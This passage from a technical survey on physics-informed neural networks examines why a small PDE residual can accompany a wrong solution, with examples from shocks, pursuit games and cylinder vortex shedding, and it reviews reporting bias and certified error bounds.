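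Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations*, changed the equation the network has to solve. They fixed a steering policy, trained a network on the linear equation for that policy's cost, used the result to improve the policy, and repeated the process. On a test problem with a known solution, the error in the gradient was nearly proportional to an Lᵖ norm of the residual at fresh points. As the problems became harder, this method became much more reliable than minimising the residual of the full equation. One possible reason is that a fixed policy cannot steer towards a small region where the residual acts as a reward.

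### A shock that gets better as its residual grows

For shock waves, the mean square has the opposite fault: it is enormous for nearly perfect solutions. The standard example is Burgers' equation without viscosity,

u_t + u·u_x = 0,

in which each value of u travels at a speed equal to that value. Where faster parts catch up with slower ones, the profile steepens until it becomes a jump, or shock. Sudden braking on a busy road produces a similar jump in the density of cars.

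Let u be 1 to the left of x = 0 and −1 to the right. The two sides push against each other equally, and the shock stays at zero. A smooth network can only approximate it, for example by

û(x) = −tanh(x/2ν),

where a smaller ν gives a steeper front. Because û doesn't change over time, its residual is

r = û·û_x = (1/2ν)·tanh(x/2ν)·sech²(x/2ν).

With the substitution s = tanh(x/2ν), the integral of its square becomes

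∫ r² dx = (1/2ν) ∫₋₁¹ s²(1 − s²) ds = 2/(15ν).

The error, measured as the area between the smoothed shock and the true one, is 4ν·ln 2, or about 2.8ν.

| ν | Area between û and the true shock | Integral of r² | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 1.33 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 13.3 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 0.0028 | 133 | 192 |

Each tenfold reduction in the error makes the integral ten times larger. By comparison, a plain ramp, û = −x on (−1, 1), has residual x, and the integral of its square is only 0.67, although the area between the ramp and the true shock is 1. Adding the squared misfit at time zero with equal weight, over a time span of 1, raises the ramp's total to 1.33, still a tenth of the total for the accurate front with ν = 0.01. A PINN can therefore lower its loss by smearing out the shock. A higher power of the residual, which helps in optimal control, would make this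 worse, because the largest residual also grows without limit.

A small mean squared residual would guarantee an accurate solution of Burgers' equation, since the area error of a smooth function grows no faster than the integral of |r|. But an accurate approximation of a shock can't have a small mean squared residual. So besides providing stability, a useful norm must give good approximations small residuals. Shocks are an extreme case, but the problem also occurs in diffusion equations whose conductivity depends strongly on direction, for which Fanaskov and colleagues found residuals of around 1 in solutions with errors of around 0.001.

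### Weak solutions and the entropy condition

Mathematicians deal with shocks by taking the derivatives off u. They multiply the equation by a smooth test function φ that vanishes at the edges of the domain, then integrate by parts:

∫∫ (u·φ_t + ½u²·φ_x) dx dt = 0.

A function that satisfies this for every φ is a weak solution, and it may contain jumps. The weak form also determines the speed of a shock, which for Burgers' equation is the average of the values on its two sides. For the smoothed shock, the integral of r·φ over x is at most 2ν times the steepest slope of φ. The weak residual therefore shrinks along with the error.

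A problem can have several weak solutions. If the starting values are reversed, so that u is −1 on the left and 1 on the right, the two sides move apart. The correct solution fills the gap with a widening ramp, u = x/t, called a rarefaction wave. But a jump that stays at x = 0 is also a weak solution, because its speed, the average of −1 and 1, is zero.

The pointwise residual cannot detect this false shock either. The smoothed false shock is +tanh(x/2ν), and changing the sign of u leaves the product u·u_x unchanged. The smoothed false and true shocks therefore have the same residual at every point, so no norm of this residual can distinguish them. Each also fits its own starting values equally well. However, for ν = 0.01, the area error at time 1 is 0.028 for the true shock and about 1 for the false one.

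The entropy condition distinguishes the true shock from the false one. In Kruzhkov's version, for any constant c, the total amount of |u − c| may decrease at a shock but must never increase. With c = 0, the flow carries |u| at a rate of ½u|u|. At the true shock, half a unit arrives from each side per unit of time, and one unit disappears. At the false shock, half a unit leaves on each side, so one unit must appear per unit of time, which the condition forbids. For a single conservation law such as Burgers' equation, exactly one weak solution satisfies the condition for every c.

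### Weak PINNs

De Ryck, Mishra and Molinaro (2022), in *wPINNs*, built the entropy condition into the loss. Their weak PINN uses one network for the solution and another for the test function. Training adjusts the test function and picks c from a list of values to maximize the violation of the entropy inequality, while adjusting the solution to minimize that violation.

They proved that the area error at the final time is at most a constant times the sum of four terms: the initial misfit, the mismatch at the ends, the largest entropy violation and a term for the limited fineness of the test functions. The last term grows with the steepness of the network's output, so a sharper shock requires finer test functions. The theorem supplies the missing stability, but without a value for the constant, it gives no numerical error bound for a particular network.

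Their relative errors over the whole time span were 0.5% for a standing shock, 1.1% for a moving one and 1.3% for a rarefaction wave. For a sine wave that steepens into a shock, the error was 3%, compared with about 24% for an ordinary PINN in earlier work. De Ryck and colleagues also trained a network on the weak form alone, with an initial condition of −1 on the left and 1 on the right. It converged to the false standing shock, so the entropy condition is needed in practice.

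Training two networks against each other is slow and unstable, and De Ryck and colleagues had to restart the test network from random weights at intervals. Gao, Huang and Di (2026), in *Efficient Weak-Entropy PINN for Solving Hyperbolic Conservation Laws*, replaced the test network with a fixed set of sines and cosines, so that a fast Fourier transform can compute all the integrals efficiently. They compared the methods on Burgers' equation with several kinds of random starting profiles, using a later implementation of the weak PINN by other researchers. The table gives average results for profiles made of two or three constant pieces.

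| Method | Relative error (root mean square) | Shocks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PINN | 8.6% | 41% |
| Weak PINN | 9.7% | 92% |
| Fixed test functions, no entropy condition | 3.7% | 82% |
| Fixed test functions and entropy condition | 1.8% | 99% |

The weak PINN's errors here can't be compared directly with the much smaller ones in the original experiments, because the error measures differ. De Ryck and colleagues measured error by area, which penalises a slightly misplaced shock far less than root mean square does. If the shock from 1 to −1 on the interval (−1, 1) is off by 0.005, the relative error is 0.5% in area and 10% in root mean square. The weak PINN also reproduced most of the shocks, unlike the ordinary PINN. But in a harder example with several interacting waves, it produced a single travelling wave and missed most of the rest.

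On the linear advection equation, where jumps travel without steepening, all the methods had errors of about 1%. The ordinary PINN's network can evidently represent a jump, so Gao and colleagues attribute its failure on Burgers' equation to the pointwise residual.

The theory is much less complete for systems of several equations, such as those of gas dynamics. These systems have no counterpart to Kruzhkov's infinite family of conditions, and De Ryck and colleagues caution that the single entropy usually available may not lead training to the physical solution. Gao and colleagues apply their method to gas dynamics with the thermodynamic entropy, but it is still not known whether weak solutions that satisfy the entropy condition are unique for general systems.

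### False valleys in a pursuit game

Control problems without noise combine both difficulties. Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Low Residuals, Wrong Value*, studied a game in which a pursuer chases a slightly slower evader around a circle. The value V is the time until capture if both play optimally, or the time remaining, τ, if that is shorter. It satisfies

V_τ = 1 − 0.2·|V_x|,

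where x is the position of the evader relative to the pursuer. Where capture is possible in time, V rises with distance at a slope of 5. The equation contains only the size of the slope, so a zigzag with slopes of 5 and −5 satisfies it everywhere except at the corners. Each false valley in the zigzag amounts to an extra place where the evader can be caught.

A smooth network rounds off the corners, so the slope is zero at the bottom of a valley and the residual there is −1. The residual is large only in a thin layer, and as the valley sharpens, the mean squared residual goes to zero while V stays wrong. The maximum norm doesn't help, because the true solution has a peak on the far side of the circle, where both ways round are equally long, and a smooth network has a residual of −1 there too.

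Jimenez and colleagues trained a standard network on the circle and on two- and four-dimensional versions of the game, with ten random starts for each. All 30 runs converged to a solution with false valleys.

| Dimensions | Median loss | Median share of states with V within 5% of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00015 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.000098 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.000043 | 16% |

The loss was lowest where the solutions were worst. A network given the distance between the players as an input found the right solution in all 30 runs, with a far lower loss. But that input contains much of the answer, because the true value depends on position only through this distance.

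Jimenez and colleagues detect the false solutions with a counterpart of the entropy condition, which for this equation allows the true solution to have sharp peaks but no sharp valleys. A user can check this from the network's output alone by computing V(x+h) + V(x−h) − 2V(x) for a small step h. The result is about 10h at a sharp valley and −10h at a sharp peak. The check caught every zigzag solution. It requires a known limit on the true solution's upward curvature, and it doesn't work for games in which the term containing the gradient is neither convex nor concave, because the true solution can then have sharp valleys as well as peaks.

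## Flow past a cylinder: when the equation has more than one solution

When water flows slowly past a cylinder, such as a bridge pier, the stream closes up smoothly behind it. At higher speeds the wake becomes unsteady, and swirls of fluid called vortices break away from each side in turn. They drift downstream in a staggered pattern called a Kármán vortex street. This vortex shedding pushes the cylinder from side to side in a regular rhythm.

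The flow depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which is the speed of the stream times the cylinder's diameter, divided by the viscosity of the fluid. Shedding occurs above a Reynolds number of about 47, according to *Physics-informed Fourier Basis Neural Network for Fluid Mechanics* (2025). With the speed and diameter both set to 1, the governing equations in two dimensions are the Navier–Stokes equations:

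u_t + u·u_x + v·u_y = −p_x + (1/Re)(u_xx + u_yy),
v_t + u·v_x + v·v_y = −p_y + (1/Re)(v_xx + v_yy),
u_x + v_y = 0.

Here u and v are the velocities along and across the stream, and p is the pressure. The first two equations are Newton's second law for a fluid, and the third is conservation of mass.

Above the threshold, these equations still have a steady solution without vortices, in which u_t and v_t are zero. It is unstable, so in a real stream any small disturbance grows until shedding begins. But it satisfies the equations and boundary conditions exactly. Its residual is therefore zero, the same as for the shedding flow, and a residual check cannot distinguish the two. An output of zero causes the same problem in the convection equation, but a smooth wake is much easier to mistake for a real flow.

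### Viscosity and pressure from velocity measurements

Raissi and colleagues used this flow for one of the best-known successes of PINNs, an inverse problem at Re = 100. They simulated the shedding with a conventional solver and took 5,000 scattered velocity readings, 1% of the available data, from a rectangle downstream of the cylinder. The network received no pressure readings, and it also had to find two coefficients. The first multiplies u·u_x + v·u_y and the corresponding expression in the second equation, and its true value is 1. The second is the viscosity, whose true value is 0.01.

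The errors were 0.078% for the first coefficient and 4.67% for the viscosity. With 1% noise in the readings, they rose only to 0.17% and 5.70%. The viscosity is probably harder to recover because it multiplies second derivatives and contributes little to the balance of forces in the wake.

The network can find the pressure because the equations relate it to the velocity. Once u and v are known everywhere, the first equation gives p_x and the second gives p_y. These slopes determine p except for a constant, since adding the same number to the pressure everywhere leaves the equations unchanged. The constant can also change over time without affecting the residual. This ambiguity is usually harmless because the force on the cylinder depends only on pressure differences. Raissi and colleagues compared plots of the recovered and true pressure and found that the patterns matched, but they didn't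 report a numerical error.

The network had little chance of converging to the steady wake in this experiment, because the velocity readings covered the whole time span and contained the vortices. In a forward problem, the network has to produce the vortices without such readings.

### PINNs that produce no vortices

Chuang and Barba (2022), in *Experience report of physics-informed neural networks in fluid simulations*, attempted the forward problem at Re = 200 with a PINN and compared it with PetIBM, their own conventional flow solver. The PINN trained for 64 hours on eight A100 graphics cards and produced no vortices. PetIBM produced them in 1.7 hours on a single K40, a card from 2013.

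The PINN's drag coefficient, a measure of the force along the stream, was 0.95, against 1.38 for PetIBM. Older calculations that assume steady flow give 0.83 and 0.97, so the PINN behaved like a steady-flow solver. Its loss had not fully settled, and Chuang and Barba could not explain the result. Their PINN did solve a simpler problem, a pattern of slowly decaying vortices with a known solution, but it needed about 32 hours to match the accuracy of a very coarse PetIBM simulation that took less than 20 seconds.

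A year later, Chuang and Barba (2023) examined the failure more closely in *Predictive Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Vortex Shedding*. They first tested their PINNs at Re = 40, where the real flow is steady. The time-dependent PINN gave a drag of 1.60, and PetIBM gave 1.63. They then trained three PINNs at Re = 200. One solved the steady equations and one the time-dependent equations, both without data. For the third, they added 16 snapshots of the PetIBM flow between times 125 and 140, about three shedding periods. One unit of time is the time the stream takes to travel one cylinder diameter.

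| Solver | Computing time | Vortex shedding | Drag coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PetIBM | 1.7 hours (K40) | from about time 75 | 1.38 |
| PINN, steady equations | 28 hours (A100) | none | 0.95 |
| PINN, time-dependent equations | 31 hours (A100) | none | 0.95 |
| PINN with data for times 125–140 | 33.5 hours (A100) | only while the data last | no settled value |

The time-dependent PINN agreed well with PetIBM until vortex shedding began, but its predicted flow stayed steady after that. The PINN with data reproduced the vortices up to time 140. By time 144 it had stopped producing new ones, and the wake gradually returned to the steady flow.

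### When a steady wake is the right answer

The PINN trained without data may have correctly solved the problem it was given. In two dimensions, the Navier–Stokes equations have only one solution for a given starting state. Chuang and Barba placed the cylinder on the centre line of a symmetrical domain and started from a uniform stream. The mirror image of the solution is also a solution with the same starting state, so the two must be identical. The exact flow therefore stays symmetrical and never sheds a vortex.

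In the PetIBM simulation, the flow sheds vortices because small numerical errors break its symmetry, much as small disturbances do in a real stream. Chuang and Barba accept that a steady flow could be valid without such disturbances. On this view, the PINN's wrong result is a model error, because the equations and starting state leave out the disturbances that start the shedding.

That defence doesn't apply to the PINN with data. Its snapshots already contained vortices, and a wake that is shedding at Re = 200 does not stop by itself. Rohrhofer and colleagues found the same failure at Re = 100. They gave a PINN data for the first half of a shedding period and trained it on the equations alone for the next two and a half periods. Its output drifted to a steady wake. Yet its loss on the equations was 0.000083, compared with 0.00021 for a network fitted to the true flow throughout, so choosing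 the network with the smaller residual would again have meant choosing the wrong one.

A simplified model shows how the residual can stay small. It represents the wake as a point that circles the origin once per shedding period. The distance A from the origin is the strength of the shedding, and it obeys

A′ = σA(1 − A²).

A = 0 for the steady flow and A = 1 for regular shedding. Suppose σ = 0.1 and the period is 5 time units.

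A steady residual of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ is roughly enough to turn a smooth wake into a vortex street in 200 time units. Near A = 0, the model behaves like u′ = λu with λ = 0.1, and the bound for that equation allows an error of about 5 billion times the residual after that time.

Stopping the vortex shedding takes a much larger residual. As A falls from 1 to 0, it has to pass 0.58, where the equation would make it rise at a rate of 0.038, so the residual must reach at least 0.038 there. If A falls at a constant rate over 20 time units, the mean squared residual during the fall is 0.0058. Averaged over the 75 units from time 125 to time 200, it is only 0.0015. The mean squared speed of the circling point during regular shedding is about 1.6, roughly a thousand times larger, so the loss would look small. A plot of the residual against time would be more informative, because the whole violation occurs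 while the vortices are disappearing.

### Spectral bias and the order of training

Chuang and Barba suggest that the cause is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slow variations before fast ones, since a steady flow does not vary in time at all. To test this, they split the output of the PINN with data into patterns, each with its own frequency and rate of growth or decay. In regular shedding, no pattern should grow or decay. The PINN reproduced the main patterns of the PetIBM flow but added several strong ones that decayed. The largest of these had a strength of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the main shedding pattern. This is consistent with spectral bias, but Chuang and Barba could not rule out that the PINN needed more training.

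Shah (2026), in *Complementary, Not Cumulative*, tested remedies on a standard benchmark at Re = 100. The cylinder in this benchmark sits slightly off the centre line of a channel, so the exact flow develops vortices even if the fluid starts at rest. At Re = 20, where the flow is steady, a PINN trained only on the equations, boundary values and starting values had errors below 3%. The same recipe failed at Re = 100, where its output collapsed to a smooth, nearly steady flow. None of the remedies fixed this on its own. Shah then added 40,000 data points from a conventional simulation, about 1% of the total.

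| Training at Re = 100 | Error, velocity along the channel | Error, velocity across the channel | Error, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 68% | 86% | 118% |
| Equations and data | 20% | 71% | 36% |
| Data only | 22% | 108% | 36% |

The velocity across the channel, which is most directly tied to the shedding, stayed poor even with data. Combining sine activation functions, which counteract spectral bias, with causal weighting reduced the average error to 4.1%. Causal weighting, also tried on the convection equation, fits earlier times first. Almost no technique beat the baseline on its own, so spectral bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Adding further techniques to these two made the results much worse. Shah had limited computing resources and trained none of the networks to convergence, so longer runs might change the ranking.

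This result, like that of Raissi and colleagues, is a reconstruction from data, so it doesn't show that a PINN can predict shedding from the equations alone.

### Vortices without data

Several groups have since obtained shedding without data, mostly by changing how the network handles time. *A physics-constrained neural solver for incompressible flows without labeled data* (2025) replaces the time derivative with differences between successive time steps, as a conventional solver does, and trains the network for each step in turn. Vortices appear even though the flow starts from rest, at Re = 100, without a deliberate disturbance. The paper compares the resulting sideways force with that from Ansys Fluent, a commercial flow solver.

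Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Computational Fluid Dynamics Algorithm and Physics-Informed Learning*, borrowed more from conventional solvers by adding loss terms based on SIMPLE, a widely used algorithm that corrects velocity and pressure together so that the flow conserves mass. Their PINN captured the onset of shedding and continued it up to time 100. Their cylinder was off the centre line, which helps to break the symmetry.

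Delcey, Regan and colleagues (2026), in *Data-free continuous-time physics-informed neural networks for vortex shedding*, kept the cylinder in the centre and time as a continuous input, but made two changes. They started the stream at speed 1.5 above the centre line and 0.5 below it, and they trained a separate network for each window of 0.4 time units, about 7% of a shedding period. Each network took its starting values from the end of the previous window.

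A small initial disturbance is apparently not enough to sustain the shedding. Delcey and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Çıbık in which a single network covered the whole time span and the wake became nearly steady again despite such a disturbance. In the simplified model, shedding that dies out within 0.4 time units gives a mean squared residual of about 6.4, roughly a thousand times the value for a fade over 20 units. A return to the steady wake within one window would therefore produce a very large residual, which may explain why short windows help.

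At first, Delcey and colleagues passed only the velocity from one window to the next. The shedding frequency and average drag were within 0.5% of those from a conventional simulation, but a plot of the sideways force looked like a staircase. More than half of the force's total variation came from jumps between windows. The pressure jumped because the equations contain no time derivative of p to link it to its previous value. Checking the residual inside each window would miss these jumps, just as sampled residuals miss a corner between collocation points.

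Delcey and colleagues then also passed the pressure from each time window to the next and added a loss term that penalises any change over time in u_x + v_y. The jumps in the sideways force became 20 times smaller, and the frequency and average drag stayed within 0.5% over five shedding periods, but the force oscillation was 11% too large. After about time 58, the drag began to drift upwards. Between times 25 and 200 it averaged 1.587, compared with 1.492 in the conventional simulation and 1.500 in the earlier version, which had the larger jumps. They suspect that pressure errors build up from window to window, but have not proved it.

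Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, add a penalty for outputs that correspond to unstable steady states. This improved the success rate on four simpler systems, including a predator–prey model. The penalty would also help in a case like the symmetrical cylinder, where the steady flow satisfies every equation but would not persist after a disturbance.

PINNs have also simulated turbulence, which is far more complex than a vortex street. *Simulating Three-dimensional Turbulence with Physics-informed Neural Networks* (Wang, Sankaran and colleagues, 2025) solved turbulent flows from the equations without training data. The networks reproduced statistics such as the kinetic energy and its distribution over large and small swirls. For a chaotic flow, this is a more sensible test than matching every swirl, because tiny errors soon change the details. It also checks more than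 the residual does, since a smooth flow with the wrong energy would fail it.

### Weak comparisons and unpublished failures

These successes show that PINNs can produce vortices without data, but not how often an attempt on a new flow will work. Estimating that requires knowing how many failures remain unpublished. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines this problem for machine-learning methods that solve equations of fluid flow.

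McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles, published up to April 2023, that compared the speed or cost of a machine-learning method with that of a conventional solver. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning did better, but they judged that 60 of the 76, or 79%, had used a weak baseline. Some had compared a fast but inaccurate network with a slow but highly accurate solver, although the solver would also be faster at lower accuracy. Others had chosen an inefficient solver. When they used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten articles, the conventional solver did better in seven.

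They also took a random sample of articles and looked at the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones.

McGreivy and Hakim left PINNs out of the 76 articles because conventional solvers were already known to be faster for forward problems. They used PINNs instead to test for selective reporting. In a random sample of 60 articles that applied PINNs to fluid equations, only 7 anywhere compared the computation required with that of a conventional solver, and 5 of those did so in the abstract. Of the 76 articles with favourable comparisons, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim describe this as evidence, but not proof, of reporting bias.

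Even moderate publication bias can make a method look far more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 groups apply a PINN to new flows and 30 succeed. If all 30 successes but only 7 of the 70 failures are published, 81% of the published articles will report success.

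## Guaranteed error bounds for trained networks

Testing a PINN at fresh points can reveal errors but cannot prove that its solution is accurate. That proof requires a certified error bound, an upper limit on the solution error that holds throughout the domain and that a user can compute without knowing the true solution. To obtain one for a trained network, the user must prove a limit on the full residual, then use the equation's stability constant to convert it into a limit on the error.

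### Why samples alone prove nothing

*Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss at a finite set of sample points cannot, by itself, bound the error at any other interior point. For any such point x₀, there is a smooth bump function that equals 1 at x₀, while it and all the derivatives used in the loss are zero at every sample point. Adding a multiple of this bump to the network's output leaves the sampled loss unchanged but can give the output any value at x₀. The theorem doesn't show that trained networks fail in this way, because a particular network may be unable to produce such a bump.

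The missing information is a limit on how abruptly the output can vary. Mukherjee and colleagues, who constructed the steepening functions with zero training error, also proved a condition that rules out such failures. If the training error goes to zero as the collocation points fill the domain, and all the networks in the sequence belong to a compact set of functions, the networks must converge to the true solution. A set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to one of its members. Continuous functions on a bounded, connected domain lie in a compact set if they share a limit on their slopes and their values at one point stay within a fixed range. The steepening functions have no common limit on their slopes. A similar theorem covers collocation points chosen at random.

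For a differential equation, the limit also has to cover the derivatives in the equation. A limit on slopes alone doesn't exclude the rounded tent, because its slope never exceeds α, however sharp its corner. Its second derivative, which appears in the equation φ″ = 0, grows without bound as the corner sharpens.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained networks on the heat equation in three dimensions and used the weights to calculate limits on the slope of each network's output. The limit fell from 5,357 to 204 as they widened the network from 800 to 6,400 neurons, using 3,000 training points each time. This fall is consistent with compactness but does not prove it, and the limits apply to the slope of the output, not the slope of its second derivatives. The theorem also describes what happens as the number of points goes to infinity, so it gives no error figure for one network trained on a fixed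 set of points.

*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives a practical example of how sampling can miss large residuals. It examines a published PINN for the diffusion–sorption equation, which describes how a contaminant spreads through groundwater while some of it sticks to the soil. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 at 10,000 random points, but 21 at a million points. The region with the large residual probably fills at most about a ten-thousandth of the domain.

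### Bounding the residual over a whole region

To prove a limit for every point, a computer has to work with ranges of inputs. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the lowest and highest possible value of each part of a formula and combines them. Take a network with two neurons,

f(x) = tanh(x + 0.1) − tanh(x), for 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5.

Over this range of x, the values of f lie between 0.075 and 0.100. The first term lies between 0.100 and 0.537 and the second between 0 and 0.462, so interval arithmetic gives bounds of −0.36 and 0.54 for f. These bounds are so wide because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, without accounting for x having the same value in both.

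Linear relaxation keeps track of x by enclosing each curve between two straight lines:

0.924x ≤ tanh(x) ≤ 0.924x + 0.014,
0.875x + 0.100 ≤ tanh(x + 0.1) ≤ 0.875x + 0.118.

Subtraction cancels most of the dependence on x, and the limits become 0.061 and 0.118. The limits also improve quickly when the computer splits the range. Halving the range makes the gap between each pair of lines about four times smaller, but only halves the excess width from interval arithmetic.

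Eiras and colleagues built their method, ∂-CROWN, on CROWN, a linear-relaxation method for proving that small changes to an image cannot alter how a network classifies it. A PINN's residual also contains derivatives of the network, and sometimes products of them. For Burgers' equation with a small viscosity, the residual is û_t + û·û_x − (0.01/π)û_xx, and the method bounds it as follows:

1. Take a rectangle of positions and times, and calculate the range of each neuron's input over it.
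2. Over those ranges, enclose tanh and its first two derivatives between straight lines.
3. Combine the lines layer by layer, following the chain rule, to get linear upper and lower limits for û, û_t, û_x and û_xx.
4. Replace the product û·û_x with linear limits. If a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, so ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀. Similar inequalities give the upper limit.
5. The residual now lies between two linear functions of x and t, whose highest and lowest values are at the corners of the rectangle.

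These limits are usually far too wide for a large rectangle, so the program finds the rectangle where the certified limit is furthest from the values found by sampling, splits it into four, and repeats the calculation. Eiras and colleagues allowed two million splits for each residual and ran everything on a laptop.

| Equation | Largest squared residual at 10,000 points | At a million points | Certified limit | Time for certification |
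|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The true maximum residual lies between the largest sampled value and the certified limit. For the last two equations, these differ by about 1%, so the maximum is known almost exactly. For the other two, the limit is six to seven times the largest sampled value. Certifying the initial and boundary values was much faster, taking at most 40 minutes.

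Certifying the Burgers network's residual took about 350 times as long as training the network, which took 13 minutes. In about three hours on the same residual, ∂-CROWN gave a limit of 13, compared with 178 for LiRPA, an existing linear-relaxation program, and 2,780 for interval arithmetic. The limit of 13 is still more than 100 times the one ∂-CROWN reached after three days.

∂-CROWN uses every weight in the network, but its result still doesn't explain how the network represents the solution.

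### From a certified residual to a certified error

Eiras and colleagues guarantee bounds on the residual but not on the solution error, and the two can differ widely. The Allen–Cahn network's largest squared residual is above 10, but its average error against a conventional solution is only about 0.008.

For Burgers' equation, the certified limit on the residual can be roughly converted into a limit on the solution's error. The squared residual is at most 0.103, so the residual never exceeds 0.32 in size. On an interval of length 2, the area bound used for shock waves then limits the area error at time 1 to 2 × 0.32 = 0.64, ignoring the small initial and boundary errors. The starting profile, −sin(πx), has a total area of 1.27, so the guarantee allows an error half as large as the original signal. The measured error was about 0.06%. Using each rectangle's own limit instead of the largest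 one would lower the bound.

Mishra and Molinaro's estimates give the general form of such a conversion:

solution error ≤ C × (residual + initial error + boundary error).

The stability constant C depends on the equation, the domain and the norms used. In their estimates it can also depend on the unknown true solution, so a user cannot calculate it. Later researchers therefore looked for bounds in which every quantity is known.

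Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, derived one for ordinary differential equations. As Fanaskov and colleagues describe it, the method uses a classical exponential bound. For an equation u′ = F(u), it has the form

|e(t)| ≤ e^(Lt)·|e(0)| + ∫₀ᵗ e^(L(t−s))·|r(s)| ds,

where L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much F can change for a given change in u. Hillebrecht and Unger tested their bound on two small problems, one of them from model-predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly predicts how a system will move before choosing its next action. They later extended the approach to the heat, transport and Navier–Stokes equations.

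For linear equations, Liu and colleagues obtain sharper bounds from the characteristic roots, the numbers λ for which e^(λt) solves the equation without its driving term. The damped-spring equation v″ + 3v′ + 2v = f has roots −1 and −2. If the residual is never larger than R and the starting values are exact, their quick formula limits the error to R/(1 × 2) = 0.5R at all times. Repeated integration takes longer but lowers the limit at time 1 to 0.20R.

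The method works less well for oscillations. An undamped spring, v″ + v = f, has the roots i and −i. Liu and colleagues use only the real parts of the roots, which are zero here, so the bound grows as Rt²/2 and reaches 5,000R at time 100. The largest error such a residual can cause by then is about 64R, because the oscillation keeps reversing the effect of earlier residuals.

They also treat first-order linear equations in two variables, following the error along paths like those of the convection equation. The bounds hold for any network, even one with random weights. But their algorithms estimate the size of the residual from a fine grid of points, so they could miss a narrow spike between points. A complete proof would also need a certified limit on the residual.

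### The heat equation with numbers

Mukherjee and colleagues carry out the whole calculation for a bar whose temperature u obeys u_t = 0.1·u_xx, with both ends at zero and a starting profile of sin(πx). The exact solution is e^(−0.1π²t)·sin(πx), whose peak falls from 1 to 0.37 by time 1.

Their network is an extreme learning machine with a single layer of 1,600 neurons, rather than a standard PINN. The hidden weights keep their random starting values, and they fitted only the output weights, by least squares. The error bound doesn't depend on the training method. To certify the residual, they divided the rectangle of positions and times into 10,000 cells and bounded the residual in each cell by linear relaxation, which took 34 minutes.

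| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest error at the ends of the bar | at most 0.000183 |
| Largest error at time zero | at most 0.000290 |
| Largest residual | at most 0.00316 |
| Constant multiplying the residual | T = 1 |
| Certified error bound | 0.000290 + 1 × 0.00316 = 0.00345 |
| Reported reference error | 0.00266 |

The bound is about 0.9% of the solution's height at time 1. It is 30% above the reference error, which would make it very tight.

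The true error is probably much smaller than 0.00266, though. Mukherjee and colleagues seem to have calculated the reference error by linear relaxation too, which would make it another upper limit. If the residual, the initial error and the boundary error all equalled their certified limits everywhere and had the same sign, the heat equation would give a maximum error of about 0.0027. A true error of 0.00266 would therefore require the network to be almost as wrong as those limits allow at every point. In the three-dimensional version of the problem, networks of the same type and width had errors below 0.0000001 at all test points. If the one-dimensional network is equally accurate, the certified bound is tens of thousands of times too large.

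Almost all the excess would come from the certified residual, which finer cells could reduce but would take more computing time. The constant T contributes little, since it overstates the worst case by only about 30%.

For the Van der Pol equation, which describes an oscillator whose damping depends on its position, Mukherjee and colleagues measured the error against a conventional solver. Over one unit of time, the certified bound was 0.017 in the mildest case, where the measured error was 0.00031, and 0.23 in the most strongly damped case, where the error was 0.0012. The bounds were about 50 and 190 times the measured errors, even though the researchers recalculated the constants over short time intervals to keep them small.

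### Lower bounds

An upper bound of 0.23 is compatible with an error of 0.2 or of zero. A lower bound helps to distinguish these cases, because it proves that the network is wrong by at least a certain amount. Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, derive one for ordinary differential equations:

|e(t)| ≥ e^(ℓt)·|e(0)| − ∫₀ᵗ e^(ℓ(t−s))·δ(s) ds.

Here δ is an upper limit on the size of the residual, and ℓ is the slowest rate at which two nearby solutions can move apart. If ℓ is negative, the solutions may approach each other. For u′ = u, with an initial error of 0.01 and a residual of at most 0.001, the error at time 1 is between 0.0255 and 0.0289.

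The formula gives no information when the network matches the starting value exactly, because the right-hand side is then zero or negative. No formula that uses only the size of the residual can avoid this, since positive and negative residuals can cancel. For linear systems, Huseynov and colleagues therefore also use its sign, which lets them calculate how much of the residual cancels.

Replacing the Lipschitz constant with the fastest rate at which solutions can separate also improves the upper bound. This rate can be negative, so the bound avoids the huge overestimate that comes from ignoring the sign of λ in a strongly decaying system. In nonlinear systems, such rates usually hold only in a limited region, so the guarantee lasts only until the network's output or the true solution might leave that region.

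### Errors at single points

An engineer may need a guarantee for one value, such as the temperature at a weld, rather than for the whole domain. Anwer and colleagues provide this for networks that output values at the nodes of a mesh, with straight-line interpolation between them. The finite-element method, a standard way of solving such equations, replaces the differential equation with a system AU = b for the nodal values U. If the network outputs Û, its residual on the mesh is the vector r = AÛ − b. Its error at a chosen point, compared with the finite-element solution, is exactly

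error = g · r,

where each entry of g gives the effect of a unit residual at one node on the value at the chosen point.

The tent α(1 − |x|) shows how this removes the gap between samples. If the mesh has a node at the corner, the finite-element residual there is 2α, the total change in slope. The matching entry of g for the value at x = 0 is ½, so the formula correctly gives an error of α. On a mesh, the output can bend only at nodes, so the residual detects every corner.

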